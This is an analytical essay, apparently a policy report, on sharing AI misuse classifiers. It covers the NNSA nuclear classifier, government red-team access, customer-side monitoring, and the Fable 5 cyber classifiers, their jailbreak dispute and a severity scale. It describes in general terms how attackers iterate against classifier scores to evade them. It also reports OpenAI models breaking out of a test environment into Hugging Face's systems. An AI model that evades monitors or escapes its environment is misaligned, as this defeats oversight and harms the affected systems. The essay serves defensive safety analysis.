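| Emotet | 1,236 |
| AgentTesla | 1,476 |
| QakBot | 4,589 |

WannaCry and Sunburst were front-page attacks, while QakBot, which began by stealing bank details and later helped other malware get in, attracted much less attention. The study left out commercial and government rules, which may have detected QakBot much sooner. The delays therefore measure only how long people who relied on free rules went without one for QakBot.

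Publication did not reliably remove bad rules. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues examined the 14,595 rules that had spread to at least three repositories. These averaged 99.45 out of 100 on an automatic check of how well they were written, but many raised false alarms or matched nothing when run on real files. One rule, which looks for a common way of encoding data as text, produced 1,337 false positives, yet people kept copying it, the situation Schneier warned about. The study also found low recall, although a rule for one kind of malware can't be expected to catch the others.

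It did not test deliberate evasion. A malware author can scan a new program with every public rule and change whatever matches before releasing it. They can also buy a commercial antivirus product and test against that, but will usually learn less about what triggered the alarm. No one seems to have published measurements of how much this difference matters, or of whether vendors' private models catch more than the public rules do.

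### How far the comparison goes

Hash matching finds images that someone has already identified, whereas a misuse classifier has to judge new requests. The Tech Coalition acknowledges that previously unseen abuse is harder to detect. Among its members, 41 companies reported using image classifiers for this in 2025, up from 13 in 2022. Those classifiers resemble misuse classifiers more closely than PhotoDNA or PDQ do, but the survey doesn't measure how often they fail. The image tools are therefore a better guide to how companies adopt shared detectors than to how attackers would treat a published misuse classifier.

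Publication looks safer for AI labs in one respect. A request that gets past an input classifier still has to draw a useful answer from the main model, whereas a spam message that gets past the filter has already reached its target.

Spam filters face new text every day, but a single missed message does very little harm. If a filter catches 99% of a million spam messages, 10,000 get through, and each wastes a few seconds of someone's time. The spammer, who earns almost nothing per message, may no longer make a profit. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one good answer, so a misuse classifier that catches 99% of such requests could still miss far too many.

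Spam filters also get quick feedback on their failures, because recipients can report the messages that get through and developers can write a new rule the same day. But someone whose weapons request gets past a classifier has good reason not to report it, so the lab may never learn that the classifier needs repair.

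## The nuclear classifier and other sharing with chosen parties

A lab can also share a classifier with only the parties it chooses, as Microsoft does with PhotoDNA. Anthropic has done versions of this with a US nuclear agency, two government testing institutes, and large customers that won't let it store their conversations.

### How Anthropic and the nuclear agency worked together

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Its staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of the models in a secure environment. The agency used this work to draw up a list of risk indicators, meant to separate conversations about building a weapon from conversations about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level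 that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations in real time, and the company announced the classifier in August 2025.

The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share its best evidence for testing the classifier. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated more test cases from them, some concerning and some benign. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

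The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Some reports misdescribed the errors, including Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, which first said the 5.2% were benign conversations labelled harmful and was later corrected. A false-positive rate of 5.2% would have overwhelmed reviewers with false alarms, because harmful conversations are so rare.

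### What 300 synthetic prompts can show

Anthropic didn't publish the number of benign prompts, but its percentages imply it. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals 5.2% of the harmful share:

harmful share = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

Out of 300 prompts, that makes about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or so, and only about 80 benign ones.

The true false-positive rate could be well above zero even though the classifier produced no false positives on 80 prompts. If the rate is q and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − q)⁸⁰. That chance stays above 5% until q reaches about 3.7%, so a one-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. For recall, the 95% interval is roughly 91% to 97%.

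The test therefore measures recall on prompts of this kind fairly well but gives very little information about false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 10 are harmful. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. With a false-positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 3,700 harmless conversations, so almost none of its flags would be right. With a rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 10 harmless conversations, and about half of its flags would be right. Both rates are consistent with Anthropic's result. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

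Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the prompts as a random sample of what users write. Anthropic generated the prompts from the agency's examples, so many may be variations on the same few questions, which would make the effective sample smaller. Anthropic also describes them as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, so success on them is weak evidence of how the classifier handles borderline questions or disguised requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier.

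The test does show that the agency could pass its judgement on to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff built a classifier from a list of indicators, and the agency's experts agreed with its labels. This worked without the experts seeing any user's conversation or Anthropic seeing the classified material behind the list.

False positives appeared once Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. Hierarchical summarisation, which considers flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on live traffic but gives no rates, so outsiders can't compare that performance with the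 test results.

### What reached other labs

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped to found, and hoped that the partnership would become a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. But sharing the approach gives other labs much less than sharing the classifier or its training data would, and a second lab could follow the blueprint only if the NNSA agreed to work with it too.

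Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum published its own findings on nuclear risk. Its *Research Update* (2026) covers a different problem, the theft of nuclear material and sabotage at civilian sites. The update grew out of workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there warned at the start that progress on AI and nuclear risks is hard without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information, so the Forum set aside weapons development and looked at the security of facilities and materials.

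The update mentions classifiers once, as a possible way "to flag keywords", which is cruder than what Anthropic says it built. It doesn't describe anything Anthropic handed over or name any lab that has adopted the nuclear classifier. The Forum's members may have exchanged more in private, but the public evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic shared anything beyond its published account or that another lab has used the classifier.

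Secrecy rules probably explain part of this. Anthropic was free to describe the steps publicly and has done so, but the valuable part is the list of indicators, which came out of a year of red-teaming by the NNSA. The agency presumably decides who else may see it. Without the list, another lab can only follow the advice to find a government partner. Mistral could in principle ask the French government, which has its own weapons experts, but a developer in a country without nuclear weapons has no equivalent to ask.

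Another drawback, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that companies without realistic information about threats find it hard to design good tests or decide how much risk is too much. The Forum's possible next steps include evaluations that need no classified information.

Other labs may also lose less by lacking this classifier than by lacking a good biological one. According to the Forum, a malicious actor's main obstacle is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, and hazardous knowledge matters less. The nuclear project is therefore better evidence of how a government can pass expertise to a lab than of how much harm such a classifier prevents.

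### Test access for two governments

The NNSA gave Anthropic government knowledge that the lab lacked. Under its arrangement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic instead opens its safeguards to government testers. Davies's team at AISI is one of the groups that found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the testers received. They tried several versions of the classifiers, including prototypes not yet deployed, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They also had versions of the models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack against an unguarded model and then refine it against stronger defences. Helpful-only versions let them judge how harmful an answer was. Anthropic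 also gave them documents on the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether their latest change to a prompt had brought it closer to passing. Anyone who downloaded a published classifier could do the same. Anthropic doesn't mention giving the institutes weights, so they probably queried the classifiers on Anthropic's systems.

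Anthropic credits the testers with several improvements. It patched weaknesses in its early classifiers and made them better at recognising disguised content. After one universal jailbreak exposed a class of vulnerability, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The institutes also advised on monitoring after release and on which of Anthropic's assumptions about attackers needed more evidence. At critical times the teams were in touch daily.

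For repairs, sharing with chosen parties has a clear advantage over publication, because Anthropic could fix each vulnerability for all its users at once. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which is one of the partners. It reports neither the number of vulnerabilities nor how much harder the classifiers became to beat, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The choice of testers also affects which faults are found. CAISI and AISI have expertise in national security, and every vulnerability that Anthropic describes is a way to get past the classifiers. None is a case of the classifiers blocking legitimate work, which is the kind of fault LatchBio found in public classifiers. Biologists given the same scores as the two institutes would probably have looked for different problems.

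### Monitoring conversations that Anthropic doesn't keep

Many companies in regulated industries buy AI services on condition of zero data retention, which means the provider discards each request after analysing it. This rules out offline detection of attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as examples espionage, extortion and sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt to find one that works. From June 2026 Anthropic therefore kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A small group of approved staff could read content that its systems had flagged.

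Banks, law firms and drug companies found this hard to accept. Rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and if Anthropic also held such data, these companies had to notify their own customers and update contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the solution Anthropic worked out with more than 100 companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026.

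The customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, but it doesn't run the detection. Rachel Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, and that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on it in "occasional 15-minute scans". Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) says that on Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within that company's environment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores and processes retained conversations itself and does not share them with the model developers.

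Amazon and Google are therefore close to being vetted parties that run a lab's misuse detection on their own machines. It is unclear whether the software includes the weights of Anthropic's classifiers, or whether engineers at the two companies can inspect it.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) lists some of its contents: the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The alert contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which receives an alert and other metadata but can't see the text.

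The customer can't fully see its own monitoring records either. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Presumably the customer's security team uses the identifiers to find the conversations in its own logs. The format may be meant to hide the reasoning, which Anthropic also stops users from extracting in other ways.

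Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic also hadn't disclosed, when it announced the system, how long a stretch of traffic the software analyzes together. Without that number, a customer can't work out what an attacker could hide by acting slowly, but an attacker also has a harder time choosing a pace slow enough to avoid detection.

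The system extends detection to traffic that customers would otherwise have kept out of reach, including requests made with a company's stolen credentials, which look ordinary individually. The thief normally wouldn't see the alerts. But each customer has to staff its own alert queue, and if the culprit works in the security team, Anthropic can see that a case exists but not what was said. Anthropic has also agreed not to train its classifiers on this data, so it depends on customers' reports to learn about mistakes. According to Exame, the monitoring doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or Anthropic's managed agents.

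Anthropic offers all this only for Claude, so it doesn't help developers of other models. But the design might answer one objection to hosted classifiers, that a defender must send its users' conversations to another company. If a cloud service can run Anthropic's detection on a bank's stored data without either company's staff reading it, it could probably run a lab's text classifier for another developer in the same way. That developer would get alerts without receiving the weights, and the lab would receive no conversations.

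### Who gets chosen

Sharing with chosen parties keeps a classifier away from most attackers. The lab can stop sending updates to a careless recipient, or cut off the recipient's access if the classifier runs on the lab's machines. It can also share material it could never publish. The NNSA was very unlikely to publish its indicators, so for nuclear weapons the alternative to selective sharing was probably no sharing.

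The protection weakens as the number of recipients grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 11% with 6 recipients, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. A leak would give attackers most of what publication would have given them, while honest developers outside the group would still have no licence, support or updates.

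A cautious lab will therefore keep the group small and prefer organisations with strong security, which in practice means governments and large companies. Anthropic's partners fit that description. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) names six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All are large American companies that can afford to build their own classifiers. The list leaves out the small developers who most need a classifier, the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models, and xAI, whose model was easy to break in FAR.AI's ranking. Google's model was also easy to break, so belonging to the Forum doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

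When a lab shares a classifier only with parties it chooses, other academics cannot check its claims. The lab may also control what the chosen parties can say. By contrast, LatchBio and Kanwat did not need permission to test public classifiers or publish unflattering results. A government institute is harder to pressure than a lone researcher, but it also has reason to withhold findings, since describing a jailbreak would help others use it.

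In these cases, either the lab or a government also decides who counts as trustworthy. Anthropic decides which companies are eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and completing the application form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. A government can also overrule the lab. In June 2026, the US ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). One expert told Reuters that the order covered even the Canadians and Britons on Anthropic's staff. A similar order could cut off updates to a developer in London or Toronto who relied on an American lab's classifier.

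A lab could give more people access to its classifier by giving each party only what its work requires. A biologist measuring false positives needs scores for a few thousand prompts, and a small developer mostly needs verdicts on its own traffic. The lab could provide both through a hosted service without sharing the weights, so admitting these users would add little to the risk of a leak. It would still need to limit queries so that an impostor couldn't use the service to practice evading the classifier. The weights could then go to the few parties that have to screen confidential material on their own machines or examine the classifier's faults in detail.

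## The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, whose rules were published and whose weights were not

In July 2026 Anthropic published detailed rules for the classifiers that keep Claude Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anyone can read what the company intends to block, but it has not released the classifiers themselves. The rules appeared after a dispute over one reported bypass had kept the model offline for nearly three weeks. The US government, Anthropic and outside security experts disagreed about whether the model had done anything dangerous.

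### From launch to redeployment

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its strongest cyber models for defence. Fable 5 was open to everyone. Its new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology research and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

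Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past the cyber classifiers within days. On the night of Thursday 11 June, the company called administration officials to share its findings, according to Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, a digest of an Axios report. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the White House by phone.

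The next day the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. US export controls treat giving a technology to any noncitizen as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later reported nearly 150. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also said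 Fable's protections were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, they wanted future AI policy to be made democratically and in consultation with industry and academia, to be enforced transparently with time for companies to fix problems, and to restrict no more than public safety requires.

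On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report.

### Competing accounts of the bypass

The government's case reached the public mostly second-hand. According to Anthropic's statement, which SC Media reported, officials cited national security and a jailbreak that involved having Fable read a codebase and fix its flaws. According to the digest of Axios' reporting, Amazon reached parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. Amazon told Axios it doesn't share details of its security discussions with governments.

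There was good reason for concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a thorough enough bypass would give anyone the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted partners.

Anthropic agreed that Amazon had found a bypass but denied that it had exposed those abilities. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Amazon's report therefore did not demonstrate a capability unique to Fable, but Anthropic's tests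 do not show whether the technique could have reached one on harder targets.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, went further. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done ordinary defensive work, since defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

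Moussouris had seen export controls cause this kind of trouble before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. In a report in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic was not paying her. Axios reported that the administration was calling her a "radical Democrat", which does not address her technical argument.

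She was at least partly right about the downside of a fix. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often. Moussouris titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the White House seemed most alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, code that shows how a flaw could be exploited. Attackers can use this code to plan a break-in, and security teams use it to understand the flaw and protect against it. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

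Some people in the security industry also criticized the open letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down offensive abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said that the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos. The signatories had called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which also conflicts with Anthropic's claims for Mythos 5. But these criticisms concern the power of the underlying model, and none of them shows that Amazon's technique got anything harmful from Fable that other models would not have provided.

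### Four categories and a safety margin

The rules that Anthropic published in July divide cyber requests into four categories. The table gives some of the examples.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security software; stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test security); writing exploits; moving from one machine to another inside a network; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
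| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing simple or known flaws; analysing logs; responding to incidents; reverse engineering malware | Allow, though some false positives will occur |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading security software, but blocks them because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. These classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in games or captcha solving, though separate classifiers block some of the activities they leave out.

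The rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find, but it tries to block the search for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. A user who asks for a code review doesn't know in advance how well hidden the flaws are, so the request may read the same in both cases. An output classifier can examine a flaw once the model has described it, but it then has to determine whether another model would have found it. The right answer will change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

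Anthropic also explained that a minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within the enlarged safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only one kind of dangerous help, unlike a universal jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. The wide margin offers real protection because an attacker has to get further past the classifier before reaching anything dangerous, but it also blocks legitimate requests that fall within it.

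Because the rules are public, outsiders can compare Anthropic's account of the Amazon report with its own categories. Finding flaws that weaker models can also find is low-risk dual use, as Anthropic says. Demonstrating how to exploit one of those flaws is harder to classify, because the rules list exploit development as high-risk dual use. Anthropic called the behaviour borderline but also described it as routine defensive work. Its argument that every other model could do the same is a good reason to think the demonstration was harmless, but the published rules don't exempt exploits that are easy to develop.

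### How the severity scale works

During the June dispute, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), along with its rules. It designed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that CJS was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

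An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. In Anthropic's example, someone uses a jailbreak to get a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The table scores that jailbreak on each axis at two dates.

| Axis | What raises the score | In December 2021 | Today |
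|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | High, because the example assumes that nothing else can find the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or types of attack | Zero if it finds only this flaw, higher if it finds others | No longer counted |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models | Depends on how much of the work the model does | No longer counted |
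| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Highest if it is public, zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | No longer counted |

The same model output would have given an attacker something unavailable elsewhere in 2021, but today a free scan would give them the same result. Scoring stops when the capability gain is zero, so today's jailbreak is CJS-0 even if the technique is public and takes no skill to use.

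Assessors can raise the final level above the provisional one but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has uncovered a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Log4Shell was such a flaw in 2021. Without this provision, a technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth and might get a low rating despite exposing servers around the world.

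The scale would probably rate the Amazon report CJS-0 or close to it, since Anthropic found that other models could do the same work. Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, and the axis that can end the scoring, which measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, is the one Anthropic had based its defence on. The axis still makes sense, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't do much extra harm, but this overlap is a good reason for someone other than the affected lab to do the scoring.

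CJS ratings also depend on what attackers could get elsewhere, so they don't measure the quality of a classifier. A weak classifier on a mediocre model could have hundreds of jailbreaks, all rated CJS-0, because the model would give attackers nothing new. When rival models improve, a lab's jailbreaks are rated less severe even if the lab has fixed nothing.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released a similar scale for the whole industry. According to Kumari's *Explained*, its aim is a common method for measuring how seriously a jailbreak undermines a model's cyber safeguards. Version 1.0 scores jailbreaks from zero to three on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It combines the first two scores to measure severity and the other two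 to measure likelihood. A three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well in an attack as it would without safeguards, and a three for scope requires the technique to work in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

The Forum's scale keeps Anthropic's moving baseline, but the Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful and should be handled through ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard security ratings. Version 1.0 is a draft open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

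### Why the text of a request is not enough

Defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws. Attackers can also locate a flaw by studying the published patch, and a test that confirms the repair may contain much of what an exploit needs. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes many cyber capabilities as "inherently dual-use" and calls on companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage the risks.

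*Same Request, Different Boundary* found that the text of a request often doesn't show whether the user has permission. Suppose someone pastes in the code of a shop's payment page and asks whether a customer could see other people's orders. The shop's developer might write exactly the same words as a thief who had stolen the code. If the request claims permission, the classifier can't verify this. Anthropic says that in its high-risk category, legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

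Looking at a user's behaviour over time helps less than one might expect. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) covers a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Security teams have traditionally treated attackers who use many techniques as more dangerous. In this group, the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap was small because AI now does much of the technical work. Whether they used a chat window or a coding tool didn't matter either.

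Using AI for the more demanding stages of an attack was a better sign of a high-risk attacker. Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare, for example by writing malware, while only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. This gives some support to rules that classify requests by activity. But penetration testers also move through networks, and the study covered only banned accounts, so it can't show how well this sign would separate attackers from legitimate testers.

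Some security professionals think the risk of helping attackers is worth taking. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers can already break into most networks when they choose to. He reasons that if a shortage of newly discovered flaws had been holding them back, AI would by now have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none. He compares AI models to Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, and fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding a program malformed input. People feared these tools too, and in his view they helped defenders more than attackers.

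The lack of a surge is only weak evidence, since many intrusions go unnoticed and the strongest models are new. Anthropic also found that the share of banned accounts it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Changes in which accounts Anthropic detected may explain part of that rise. Still, older tools such as Metasploit required more skill from their users, so their history may be a poor guide to models that do the difficult parts themselves.

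### The blocked investigators and verified access

Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders responding to an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on closed models including Claude Opus and Fable blocked its reverse engineering because they misclassified it as attempted exploitation. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

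Anthropic's published rules list incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. If Hugging Face's requests matched those descriptions, blocking them was a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. CBS News doesn't report what the requests were or which safeguard blocked them, so the public can't tell whether the cause was the wide margin, the classifier added after the Amazon report, or a refusal by the model itself. The case also shows that blocking requests can push defenders to open-weight models, whereas the usual worry is that it pushes attackers there.

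In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which reduces blocking for professionals whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and finding vulnerabilities in systems the applicant owns or maintains. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

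Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under these arrangements on ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts on the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The challenges were the same each time, so the differences came from what Anthropic knew about the user.

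These are among the few block rates that Anthropic has published for its cyber safeguards, but they come from only ten different challenges. If repeated attempts at the same challenge tend to give the same result, blocking all ten is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The test also had no harmless tasks, so it could not measure false positives.

Verification also creates problems. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, which is too slow for a company that has just discovered a break-in and hasn't already applied. Red Team applications can take a few weeks, and individual researchers can't apply for that tier at all. The programme also requires customers to let Anthropic retain data, although some that already had zero retention were exempt until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available.

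### What publishing the rules achieved

Publishing the rules helped users most directly. Before July, a security team whose request Fable blocked could not tell whether Anthropic had intended the block. Now the team can check the list and report a false positive if the task is benign, or argue that the rule is wrong. Moussouris and Anthropic disagree about whether some proofs of concept should count as defensive, and a written rule is easier to debate than an unexplained block.

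The severity scale gives governments and labs specific questions to settle, such as whether weaker models can do the same thing, which both sides can test. Anthropic investigated that question with the government over the two weeks after the models went offline. With an agreed scale, they might have done so before anyone imposed controls.

The US government has been less open about its own standards. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models, but doesn't plan to publish the details. Semafor's writer thought this mattered little for now, because the government had not yet worked out much to hide. But even if a lab publishes its own rules clearly, it can't predict which finding would bring another order like the one in June unless it knows the government's criteria.

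Attackers probably gained little from the published list of rules. Amazon's researchers found their bypass before the list was published, so keeping the rules private had not prevented that bypass. Attackers could also have guessed without the list that a lab would block ransomware.

Outsiders still can't measure how well the classifiers work. The figure of over 99% applies to one known technique. Anthropic added that government researchers at CAISI found the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gave no numbers. The list does allow one useful test, in which an outsider could write a thousand requests that fit the benign category, send them to Fable and count how often a notice appears that it has switched to a weaker model. This would give a false-positive rate for those requests, but not for real traffic, because only Anthropic knows what mix of requests users send.

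Measuring recall is harder, because testers would have to send prohibited requests and might lose their accounts. FAR.AI's ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures an attacker's costs, not recall. Anthropic describes the list as the classifiers' intended behaviour and says that this may change, so readers can't tell from the list how often the classifiers behave as intended.

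Another developer can reuse Anthropic's rules but not its classifiers, and could turn the rules into a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard within an afternoon. But the rules name activities and include no labelled requests, so they wouldn't help gpt-oss-safeguard with borderline cases. The developer would also have to rewrite the rule on finding vulnerabilities, because it depends on how the developer's model compares with others.

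### Reporting jailbreaks

To repair a private classifier, a lab relies partly on outsiders to report what gets past it. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

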